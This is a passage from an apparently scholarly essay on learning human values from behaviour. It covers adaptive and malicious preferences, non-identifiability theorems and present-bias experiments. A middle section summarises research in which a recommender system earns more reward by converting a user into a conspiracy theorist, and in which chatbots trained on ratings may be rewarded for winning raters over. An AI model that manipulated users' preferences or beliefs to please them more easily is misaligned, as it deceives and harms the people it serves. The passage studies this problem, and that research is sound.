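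Dale and Saad think inverse reinforcement learning would not deal with the problem, because even a system that had inferred people's values correctly might revise those values when it came across a debunking argument. Engineers could try to train it on examples of people responding well to such arguments, but experts disagree about what responding well would be, so there is no large, uncontroversial set of examples. The system might also learn the lesson too broadly. If it learned to discount prejudice against outsiders because that prejudice stems from tribal instincts, it might go on to discount people's special concern for their friends and family. Dale and Saad therefore think designers should err on the side of systems that revise their values too little, since a mistaken revision could make a safe system dangerous. The same caution applies to any learner that filters preferences by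 origin, because the origins of almost every human preference are unflattering in some way.

### Identical choices with different histories

A learner that discounts suspect preferences must first identify them. Sen pointed out that a rich person who fasts and a poor person who starves may eat the same amount, although only the rich person could eat more. An observer who knew what each could afford would see the difference. But people with the same options can still have different histories, which an observer couldn't learn from their options alone.

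Suppose two women with equal budgets shop at the same store and buy the same plain food every week. One grew up with luxuries and gave them up after long thought. The other grew up poor, recently gained a decent income, and has never thought of better food as meant for her. Any method that uses only their options and purchases must reach the same conclusion about both. Another year of receipts wouldn't help, because the women differ in their past and not in what they buy.

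Knowing where a preference came from might not be enough either. In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. Both crave and take the drug, but one hates his craving and wishes it did not move him, while the other is content with it. They could have become addicted in the same way. Frankfurt suggested that the important question is whether a person wants to be moved by the desire. Marilyn Friedman and other critics objected that this higher-order attitude has an origin too. A woman brought up to defer to men may wish she felt less resentful, and her resentment may be a better guide to what she values than that wish.

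According to Elster, an observer could check whether a preference reverses when a lost option returns. Preferences that come from adaptation tend to reverse, whereas those that come from experience tend to last. If the fox gets a ladder and eats the grapes, he probably never really believed they were sour. This test is not conclusive. If the second shopper tries the better food and switches to it, she may have thrown off an old adaptation, or the store's advertising may have given her a new taste. If she doesn't switch, she may really like plain food, or may still feel that the rest is not for her. Someone also has to change her options to run the test, and a machine that does this to learn her preference is already influencing it.

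### Harm to the chooser and harm to others

A preference can do harm even when nothing is wrong with how it formed. Gabriel gives three objections to aligning AI with revealed preferences. One is that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. If discrimination has taught people to expect little, a system that responds to their preferences may reproduce that discrimination. Another is that people prefer things that harm them. They may not know about the harm, or they may be addicted, give far too much weight to the present, or want to hurt themselves. The third is that people have preferences about how others live, and some preferences are malicious. If a machine counted these automatically, one person's dislike of another's sexuality would become a reason to restrict it.

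Gabriel also argues that a larger or better dataset will not remove the problem, because designers who want a machine to learn values from human conduct still have to decide whether to include the conduct of sociopaths and fanatics.

Self-harm and harm to others need separate treatment, because "it's her own life" answers only the objection to self-harm. The economist John Harsanyi held that morality requires maximising the satisfaction of everyone's preferences, but in a 1977 essay he excluded those that express sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they survived correction for errors of fact and reasoning. He argued that we have reason to care about other people's preferences only because of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite.

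Suppose a thousand people would each gain 1 unit from watching a broadcast of someone's humiliation, and the victim would lose 500. The broadcast produces a net gain of 500 if every preference counts, but a loss of 500 if malicious enjoyment doesn't.

Critics can fairly ask what justifies Harsanyi's exclusion, since a sadist's frustration is as real as anyone's. He answered that a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but that the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be heard. This is a moral judgement about preferences that does not come from preferences, and Harsanyi's theory was supposed to need few such judgements. His list could also exclude justified complaints. If Jayamma had resented the men who earned more for lighter work, she would have been making the complaint that Nussbaum thought justified, and a machine told to ignore resentment might have ignored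 it.

Applying the exclusion to a learning system would require one more piece of information. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell discusses a simple model in which Alice's utility depends on her own well-being and on Bob's:

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + c × w(Bob)

The number c is positive if Alice cares about Bob and negative if she wishes him ill. Russell suggests, following Harsanyi, that designers might have a machine ignore a negative c. But if Alice outbids Bob for a house, she may want the house or just want to keep him from having it, and her bid looks the same in either case.

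### Consumer sovereignty and the danger of paternalism

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that people's own choices should determine what an economy produces for them. Its defenders can accept Harsanyi's exclusion, since the principle does not require letting people pay to harm others, but they object to second-guessing what people choose for themselves. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill gave one of their main arguments, that each person knows her own circumstances and feelings far better than any outsider can.

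They can also point to the record of outsiders who claimed to know better. Psychiatrists long classified homosexuality as an illness, and this theory of its origin let them treat a person's wish for a partner as a symptom. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that anyone who claims to speak for other people's "real" selves can ignore what those people actually want and bully them in the name of those selves. Those who do the correcting also have interests of their own. The company that runs the feed, for example, would benefit from the conclusion that the woman's blocker was an effect of social pressure and that her clicks express her true self.

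These arguments are strongest against an observer who reasons from "this choice is weak evidence of what she values" to "so I may decide for her". The first statement does not support the second, since the observer could ask her, offer her more options or leave her alone. However, an AI assistant can't always avoid deciding. If it controls whether the site unlocks, it has to either unlock the site at midnight or keep it locked.

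John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that if producers create the desire for their goods through advertising, satisfying that desire is no great benefit. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that very few wants are innate. People would not want novels or symphonies if nobody had produced any, he argued, but it does not follow that literature and music are unimportant. He added that each producer can try to influence what people want, but no single producer can determine it.

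Hayek's first point is a good reply to anyone who would discount every acquired taste. His second depends on how much influence a producer has. It is plausible for novelists, who compete with one another and can't see what each reader does on each page, but less plausible for a system that chooses what one person sees for several hours a day, records her reactions and adjusts what it shows her next.

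### When the learner changes the preference

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out a mathematical model of such a system. Instead of a single reward function, their model has a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action affects both the outside situation s and the state of mind. The model represents this as a probability for each next pair, given the current pair and the action:

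T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The person can therefore score the same action one way now and another way after the system has influenced her. The system's designers have to choose which scores count before it can maximise anything.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob begins as someone who would hate to see them. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores are:

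| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose that the system acts three times. If it shows conspiracy theories every time, natural Bob is there for the first showing and converted Bob for the other two. The totals depend on whose scores the designers use:

| Scores that count | Always show | Never show |
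|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 30 |

A system that maximises the sum of Bob's scores at each step will convert him if there are at least three steps. Conversion gives a bad score for one step but makes Bob much easier to please afterwards. Over H steps, converting him scores −100 + 100(H − 1) and not converting him scores 10H, so after thirty steps the totals are 2,800 and 300. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. This objective is also the closest to Rothbard's principle, since it treats each moment's ranking separately.

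Using Bob's scores at the end is worse. The system then has an incentive to convert him even if it acts only once, because Bob will judge the outcome after he has been converted and will be pleased with it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training a chatbot on people's ratings of answers they have already read, which may reward it for winning the raters over.

Using Bob's initial scores protects him in this example, much as the woman's blocker was meant to protect her. But if he had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would act to keep him one, and would convert him back if he lost interest. This rule also doesn't always prevent influence. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. A system that optimizes for that ambition pushes him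 into poetry and keeps him there after he comes to hate it.

Limiting the system to planning a step or two ahead would stop it from converting Bob to raise his later scores, because the benefit comes too late, but it would encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait pleases a reader at once and loses her trust later, so a system that plans only a step or two ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

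Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has the energy. She scores a nudge at −100 when tired and 100 when energised. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, though Carroll and colleagues note that this may be paternalistic, since she may have every right not to be bothered. The two cases are mathematically identical, so any reason to treat them differently has to come from outside the model's states, actions and scores.

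Covert influence might be part of the difference. Diana can know exactly what her trainer is doing and still be grateful. Bob might lose his new enthusiasm if he found out that the system had converted him because believers are easier to please. Or he might reply that he doesn't care why it showed him the truth.

One of the rules that Carroll and colleagues propose gives no version of a person priority over the others. It permits a policy only if every version considers the results at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among those policies, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. Natural Bob objects to any showing, so the system leaves him alone, and it never nudges Diana for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids too much.

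These examples are small and invented, and some of the arithmetic is open to question. Adding natural Bob's −100 to converted Bob's 100 assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is contested. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a feed that has to show something. But the difficulty remains even though the system in these examples already knows all of Bob's reward functions, which is far more than any real learner knows. Better inference from his behaviour would therefore not remove it.

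### Limits on how a system may change someone

Later work has looked for rules that allow some influence on preferences but not all. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test of harming no version of the person, so a system that follows the test will often do nothing. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not always bad, and want designers to limit how a system may change people. They also discuss full-stack alignment, a 2025 proposal to represent values through norms, roles and obligations at several levels, from individual machines to institutions. They think it describes what coherence between the levels would look like but not how to achieve it.

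Their own model divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. One of their limits concerns conflict between these layers. If D measures how strongly the layers disagree at time t, a policy is acceptable only if

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

where γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflicts less weight, and ε is the amount of conflict that designers are willing to permit. A feed that makes the woman want to scroll more each night, while she remains committed to getting up early, would use up this allowance. But the feed could also satisfy the limit by wearing down her commitment until every layer favoured scrolling.

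Another limit is that a person should be able to look back and endorse what happened, judging by the preferences she ends up with. Used alone, this limit has the same weakness as counting Bob's scores at the end, because converted Bob endorses his conversion. Kanwal and Tran also require that changes in people's values be well grounded in evidence and that manipulation be bounded, and these conditions would have to exclude cases like Bob's. Their paper sketches a framework but reports no tests of it, and someone would still have to choose ε.

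Kanwal and Tran's framework does help with Bob and Diana, because it represents a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. An auditor could therefore check whether the system had made Bob's beliefs less accurate, without first deciding which of his preferences was the real one. Diana's trainer would pass this check, and the system that converted Bob would fail it. The check would not detect anything wrong with the woman's feed if the feed had changed what she wanted without telling her anything false.

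## Mathematical results on what behaviour can identify

An observer could know what a person would do in every situation and still not know what she values. Her values would then not be identifiable, in the mathematical sense that no amount of data about her behaviour would determine them uniquely.

### The blocker case with numbers

Suppose that an evening of scrolling gives the woman 10 units of enjoyment tonight and causes her 16 units of tiredness tomorrow, and that going to bed counts as zero. Suppose also that she has present bias, or gives extra weight to what happens now, and that she counts everything later at half its value.

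In the morning, the enjoyment and the tiredness are both still to come, so she halves both. At night, she halves only the tiredness:

morning: ½ × 10 − ½ × 16 = 5 − 8 = −3

night: 10 − ½ × 16 = 10 − 8 = +2

So she installs the blocker in the morning and switches it off at night. If she weighted all times equally, she would value scrolling at 10 − 16 = −6 whenever she considered it.

An observer who sees only the night can explain the +2 in at least three ways:

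- The tiredness costs her only 8, and she discounts nothing.
- It costs her 16, and she halves it because it comes tomorrow.
- It costs her 16, but at midnight she believes it will cost 8, as Socrates would suggest.

Scrolling is worth 2 to her on the first explanation, and −6 on the other two.

A learner that uses the Boltzmann choice model considers only the first. With β = 1, a person who sees a gain of 2 in scrolling will scroll with probability

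e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

The learner runs this calculation backwards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from sequences of choices, and both groups rely on the same step. Under the model, the logarithm of the odds between two actions gives the difference in their value. If the woman scrolls on 88 per cent of nights, the learner calculates

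ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

and concludes that she gains 2 from each evening of scrolling, although on her undiscounted account she loses 6. Someone with the same β who acted on the undiscounted account would scroll about one night in 400. Watching her for another thousand nights would only make the learner more certain of its answer. The size of the supposed gain depends on β, since the same record implies a gain of 4 if β is ½ and a gain of 1 if β is 2.

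### What the morning adds

Suppose the learner also sees that she installs the blocker on 95 per cent of mornings. By the same formula, she values installing it about 3 more than not installing it. If she expects to scroll whenever the site is open, and installing the blocker has no value in itself, then at breakfast she values an evening of scrolling at about −3.

This excludes the explanation on which tiredness costs 8 and she discounts nothing, provided that her values stay the same all day. Such a person would see a gain of 2 in the morning as well, and would have little reason to block the site. But the morning doesn't settle the amounts. Let b be the enjoyment, c the cost and w the weight she gives to anything later. Then:

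w(b − c) = −3 and b − wc = 2

The two equations have three unknowns. A weight of ½ gives the original values of 10 and 16, with an undiscounted loss of 6. A weight of ¾ gives 20 and 24, with a loss of 4, and a weight of ¼ gives a loss of 12. Scrolling is a loss in all three cases, so the learner might conclude that the woman is right in the morning and wrong at night.

That conclusion depends on having assumed that nearness is what distorts her choices. She might instead see things correctly at night, and underrate in the morning how much she will enjoy the evening. Or her expectation of tomorrow's tiredness might change during the day. All of these fit both of her choices exactly:

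| What is true of her | Her sum in the morning | Her sum at night | What scrolling is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment 10, cost 16; she halves whatever comes later | 5 − 8 = −3 | 10 − 8 = +2 | −6 |
| Enjoyment 10, cost 8; in the morning she counts the enjoyment at half | 5 − 8 = −3 | 10 − 8 = +2 | +2 |
| Enjoyment 10, cost 13; at night she expects a cost of 8 | 10 − 13 = −3 | 10 − 8 = +2 | −3 |

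An assistant that accepted the first row would keep the site locked, while one that accepted the second would unlock it and might suggest that she stop installing blockers. To favour her morning preference, an observer must also assume that she judges poorly when the enjoyment is near but not when it is distant. That assumption may be right, but her regret at breakfast can't confirm it, because by then she is tired and the enjoyment is over.

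### Planners and reward functions

The blocker case involves one woman and two choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the same difficulty arises for anyone whose rationality is unknown. They describe a person as a pair. One member is a reward function R, which stands for what she wants. The other is a planner p, the process, rational or not, that turns R into behaviour. Her behaviour is a policy π, a rule that gives her action in every situation. A pair fits her if

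p(R) = π

They assume that the learner already knows π completely and knows how the world responds to each action. It can therefore predict her perfectly and has nothing left to learn by watching her.

It follows that every reward function fits every policy, because any R fits π when paired with a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function until someone assumes something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an assistant in this position follows, there is some reward function by which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

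A planner that ignores its input sounds like a cheat, and most people would expect a sensible learner to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore concentrate on three "degenerate" pairs that fit any behaviour and are also very simple:

- The woman wants nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the highest immediate reward.
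- She is perfectly anti-rational. Her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

An assistant that believed she wanted nothing would have no reason to help her with anything. If it believed she wanted whatever she did, it would help her install the blocker at breakfast and switch it off at midnight. If it believed she was anti-rational, it would try to prevent both.

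The change that produces the anti-rational pair can be made to any account of a person. If the reward function's sign is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given, the behaviour stays the same. Every sensible account of the woman therefore has a matching account in which she wants the reverse. The Boltzmann formula allows this too, since a gain of −2 with β = −1 also predicts scrolling on 88 per cent of nights.

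### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and Occam's razor tells them to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the behaviour, and this takes only a short instruction. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
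2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the shortest that any fitting pair could be.

As an invented example, suppose the shortest program for everything the woman would do takes 1,000 lines, and each conversion takes 5. Every pair that fits her behaviour then needs at least 995 lines, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,005, so a sensible account of her could be at most 10 lines shorter than the degenerate pairs.

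Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible account to be much longer, because it must specify how far each of her choices falls short of what she wants. They give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of people's errors would have to include such details. Judgements about what counts as an error also vary between cultures, between individuals, and even with the order in which an interviewer asks the questions.

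Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. But they prove that the anti-rational twin of any account is about as simple as the account itself. This result is enough to show that we can't learn whether the woman wants something or its opposite by favouring simpler accounts.

The proof assumes a programming language in which the conversions are short. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible account, but they would need to know that account already. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. If running time counts as well as length, the pair on which she wants nothing still does well, because its planner runs as fast as a program that only reproduces her behaviour. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three standard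 pairs, but a learner could describe her as wanting nothing in some situations and wanting whatever she does in the rest, which spreads the complexity between the two.

The learner needs a normative assumption about either people's errors or the reward functions they are likely to have. One example is that giving less weight to tomorrow is a mistake. Another is that people are not trying to bring about what they least want. Few people would think to state this second assumption, but a machine cannot learn it from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is without some further premise.

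### Replies to the theorem

Every day, people work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for a machine to infer the rest. On this reading, the theorem is a reason to choose the assumptions carefully rather than give up. However, people agree most readily where the answer is obvious. Almost everyone would reject the idea that the woman is anti-rational, but sensible people could disagree about whether the first or second row of the table describes her better.

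A stronger reply is that the observer could look at how her behaviour comes about. The theorem concerns what a person does, and two different processes can produce the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very good hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She stays in rather than folding. She may want to win money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be judging his hand by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but staying in is rational in both cases.

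Suppose Alice is a computer program. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and stays in when that chance is below one half, she wants Bob to win. This assumes that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. For a human Alice, someone would have to find out what her brain states represent, which is also a hard problem. But the reply shows that the theorem is about the limits of what behaviour can reveal, and that other evidence may reveal more.

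What the woman says is also behaviour, so if π covers everything she would do, it includes her answer to any question. The account on which she wants nothing also predicts that she will say "I'd rather have slept". To learn what she values by asking her, the observer has to assume that her sincere statements tend to match her values. This assumption is mild and widely shared, but Huckleberry Finn's remarks about what he ought to do show that it can fail.

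Other researchers have tried to explain biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. If they succeeded, a learner would have an independent theory of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

Finally, the learner may not have to infer the planner and the reward function together. In their longer study of inverse reinforcement learning, Skalse and Abate describe the theorem as a result about learning both from a single stream of data. A designer might first learn the planner by studying how people err in tasks where their aims are known, such as puzzles with a prize, and then use it elsewhere. This avoids the theorem, but it assumes that people make the same kinds of error in puzzles as they do when using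 a phone at midnight.

### When the observer knows how she discounts

Suppose the observer knows exactly how much weight the woman gives to the future. Her behaviour can still fit more than one reward function, as Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same proportion. A person who discounts this way never reverses her ranking of two plans merely because time has passed, and no other form of discounting has this property. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In one version, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t), so the weights run 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

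In the paper's example, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit of having exercised is worth 30. Going home is worth nothing. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1

But once she has the membership, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away:

−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1

She would now rather go home. What she does depends on how she handles the reversal. A resolute agent follows the original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership, not expecting her ranking to change, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that she wouldn't exercise and never buys the membership. The same reward function and discounting produce three patterns of behaviour, so an observer needs to know which kind of agent she is before inferring anything from her behaviour.

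Skalse and Abate give each of these agents Boltzmann-style noise. They assume that there are finitely many situations, that every episode ends, and that the learner knows the type of agent, the discounting, the noise level and how the environment works, and sees the agent's exact choice probabilities. They prove that for any reward function there is still another that leads to the same choices under the agent's own discounting, but to a different best course of action for someone who discounts exponentially. This holds in almost any such environment, as long as the agent and the exponential discounter give the next step different weights relative to the present. The result covers the woman, because her weight is ½ and someone who treats all times equally gives the next step a weight of 1.

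The blocker case shows how this can happen. At night, an enjoyment of 10 and a cost of 16 come to +2 when she halves the cost. An enjoyment of 2 and no cost at all also come to +2. The morning seems to exclude the second possibility, but it does so only if installing the blocker is worth nothing in itself. If installing it gives her 4 units of satisfaction, perhaps because it makes her feel in control, then in the morning blocking is ahead by

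4 − ½ × 2 = 3

which is exactly what the learner saw. Undiscounted, an evening of scrolling is now worth +2 instead of −6. Most people would find it more plausible that she installs the blocker for its effect, and a designer could build that in. The theorem allows every action in every situation to have a reward of its own, so restrictions of this kind have to come from outside the data.

Economists have also looked for present bias in the timing of people's actions, because someone who leaves a task until the deadline seems to be overweighting the present. Paul Heidhues and Philipp Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that timing alone can't reveal it. They assume that the net payoff from doing the task is drawn at random each period from the same distribution, which the economist doesn't know. A person who hasn't yet done the task becomes more likely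 to do it as the deadline approaches. Any record with this pattern fits any degree of present bias, given a suitable distribution of payoffs, as long as the person foresees her bias either completely or not at all.

For instance, suppose the woman has three evenings to file a form and no present bias. Each evening, the payoff from filing is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. On the last evening she files whatever the payoff. On the second, waiting is worth 0.5 on average, so she files only if that evening's payoff is higher, which happens half the time. On the first, waiting is worth 0.625, so she files with probability 0.375. Her chance of filing, if she hasn't already, rises from 37.5 to 50 to 100 per cent, and she leaves the form until the last evening nearly a third of the time, which looks like procrastination even though she is only waiting for a convenient evening.

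### Beliefs and preferences together

Choices over time depend on what a person wants, what she thinks will follow from each action, and how she weighs the future. Rawat and Rust compare the number of these unknowns with the number of facts an observer can learn from behaviour. With two situations and two actions in each, their formula gives 11 unknowns, but the observer sees only two independent choice rates. Adding situations widens the gap.

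They also show how easily a model can fit behaviour without capturing what produces it. One can score each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the woman at night, scrolling then scores ln(0.88) ≈ −0.13 and sleeping scores ln(0.12) ≈ −2.12. The scores differ by 2, so they reproduce her behaviour exactly. Scoring actions this way is a smoother version of the account on which she wants whatever she does.

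Such scores can give wrong predictions when circumstances change. If her employer let her start work at noon, so that a late night did her no harm, the gain from scrolling would rise from 2 to 10 on the discounting account, and she would scroll almost every night. The logarithmic scores would still predict 88 per cent. Watching her in new circumstances can therefore rule out some accounts. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that, if the person fits a Boltzmann-style model, observing her in two environments where her actions have sufficiently different effects determines her rewards up to a constant.

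But the noon start would still leave some explanations of the night indistinguishable. Whether the tiredness was worth −8 to her, or −16 and she gave it half its weight, removing it raises the gain to 10. Armstrong and Mindermann point out more generally that observing behaviour in more environments can resolve other ambiguities about a reward function, but not necessarily the ambiguity that comes from an unknown planner.

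Economists usually add assumptions to settle what behaviour alone cannot. One is rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs about what follows from their actions match the real probabilities. This rules out the woman misjudging tomorrow's tiredness, so an economist who adopts it cannot test the Socratic explanation. Another is that the observer knows the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation, as the blocker example did by setting the value of going to bed at zero. If beliefs and discounting are also known, this determines all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that the anchor assumption is "far from innocuous". If the anchor is wrong, the model can still fit every observed choice, but the rewards it yields will be wrong and its predictions for new circumstances may be too.

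An observer who knows what people want can also infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win the game they are serving. By taking this goal as known and restricting the form the players' beliefs could take, the researchers could infer how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. No one can assume as safely what the woman wants from her evening.

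### People who are still learning what they like

The results so far concern people whose behaviour has settled. A new user of a film service may try several genres before finding out that she likes thrillers, so her early choices reveal little about her taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a predictor can infer from such a person's choices when it cannot observe how much she enjoys them.

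The first case is a "no-regret" learner. Regret is the total amount by which her choices have fallen short of the best fixed choice, and a no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The predictor can work out such a person's preferred action but not, in general, anything else about her preferences. If she picks thrillers every time, she may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally. Her choices would be the same in both cases, so any guess the predictor makes could be badly wrong in one of them, however long it watches.

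Even the success in finding her preferred action is less impressive than it sounds, because the method behind the guarantee just predicts that her favourite is whatever she chose last time. This does nearly as well as she does because she is assumed to be a no-regret learner, which by definition means that her choices become good.

The predictor can learn more from someone who keeps making certain kinds of mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a person who follows the Boltzmann model using her current estimate of each option's reward, and whose estimates converge on the truth. She still chooses worse options occasionally, but less often the worse she thinks they are. The predictor can therefore use the frequencies of her choices to recover the whole reward function, with an average error that shrinks over time. This requires the predictor to know β and the overall level of the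 rewards, and the guarantee is weaker if she hardly ever picks some of the options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture how closely the predictor can match her choice probabilities, but leave this unproven.

Both models assume that experience brings people closer to what they really want. If the woman's present bias never fades, she fits neither. By her undiscounted valuation, she loses 6 on each of the 88 nights in 100 when she scrolls, an average of more than 5 a night, and that average doesn't shrink. A predictor that modelled her as still learning would predict that her habits will improve, and would eventually treat the habit she kept as what she wanted.

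### Hidden bias and intervention

A bias can also affect what people learn from experience. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a simulated user who chooses repeatedly between options that each have a fixed probability of turning out well. She doesn't know these probabilities at first and updates her beliefs sensibly, but she may misperceive the outcomes. An observer sees only her choices.

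In their first model, the misperception has nothing to do with what she already believes. She registers a good outcome as good with probability u, and a bad outcome as good with probability v. If an option really turns out well with probability μ, she experiences it as turning out well with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose she notices only half of her good evenings and never mistakes a bad one for a good one, so that u = ½ and v = 0. If 80 per cent of her evenings with friends go well, only 40 per cent will seem good to her. She is then as likely to make any given sequence of choices as an unbiased person who starts with the same beliefs, whose evenings with friends really do go well 40 per cent of the time, and whose other options also go well half as often as hers. Biechy and colleagues prove that no test based on choices alone can tell the two apart better than guessing, however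 long the record. The classifiers they trained on simulated choices were right 50 per cent of the time.

This need not prevent us from inferring her preferences. The formula adjusts every option by the same rule, so the best option stays the best as long as u is greater than v. The order reverses only if she is more likely to register a bad outcome as good than to register a good outcome as good. At the extreme, u is 0 and v is 1, and she mistakes every success for a failure and vice versa. This case resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational agent, and a designer could exclude it with the same kind of normative assumption.

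The second model represents confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. The more confident the user is that an option is good, the more likely she is to register its failures as successes. With some probability, she settles permanently on a worse option. In one simulation with four options, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 rounds.

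An observer can detect this bias by making the user's favoured option fail several times in a row and seeing what she does next. An unbiased user switches to another option, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In simulations, this test distinguished the two types almost completely after 16 rounds when the observer could make the user keep choosing the option, and after 27 when it had to wait for her to choose it herself.

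Biechy and colleagues prove that observation can't reveal the first kind of misperception and that intervention can reveal confirmation bias. The title suggests that intervention succeeds where observation fails, but they don't prove both for the same bias. Whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias remains an open question. Forcing failures doesn't reveal the bias of the woman who overlooks half of her good evenings, because she registers bad evenings exactly as an unbiased person would.

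The simulations involved no human users, and real people who hit 16 failures in a row might leave out of annoyance, whatever they believed. Biechy and colleagues say that nobody should fabricate outcomes in practice, and that any real test should use low stakes, informed consent and counter-evidence that users can check. They also point out that detecting a bias doesn't by itself correct it or make the user better off. An assistant that detected that the woman was ignoring her bad nights on the feed would still not know how she would weigh those nights if she noticed them.

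## Experiments and field studies of people who act against their own plans

The woman with the website blocker and the weight of ½ she gives to tomorrow are invented, but economists have used tedious tasks, bank accounts, gym records and phones to measure how far real people depart from their plans. Someone who departs from a plan may have changed her tastes since making it, been mistaken about what it would involve, or acted against her better judgement.

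### Work planned for later and work due today

Early experiments on present bias mostly used money. Experimenters might ask a participant what sum today she would value as much as $50 in a month, and what sum in a month she would value as much as $50 in two months. If the first sum was smaller, they usually called her present-biased. But she might have doubted that they would pay her later, and she didn't have to spend the money on the day she received it. When experimenters made later payments as reliable and as easy to collect as immediate ones, the bias nearly vanished on average.

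For *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week study of how people divide work between dates. The tasks were copying rows of blurred Greek letters and clearing lines in the game Tetris, and each took a little under a minute. In week 1, participants divided tasks between week 2 and week 3. In week 2, when the earlier date had arrived, they divided them again without seeing their first answers. One of their divisions, chosen at random, then determined how much work they had to do on each date. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so the pay did not depend on when people chose to work.

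The 80 participants in the main analysis planned to do an average of 26.6 tasks on the earlier date, but when that date came they chose to do 24.1, about 9 per cent fewer. Augenblick and colleagues estimate that people gave anything later 0.89 of the weight they gave to the present. In choices about money, the weight was between 0.97 and 0.99.

A weight of 0.89 would not have kept the woman up. With her enjoyment of 10 and her tiredness of 16, the sum at night would be

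10 − 0.89 × 16 ≈ −4

and she would go to bed. Her plan would fail only if the tiredness cost between 10 and about 11. Present bias of this size therefore changes decisions only when the options are nearly equal. The average hides a lot of variation, though. By the estimates for individuals, 56 per cent of participants were present-biased about work, while 29 per cent leaned the other way and took on more when the day came than they had planned.

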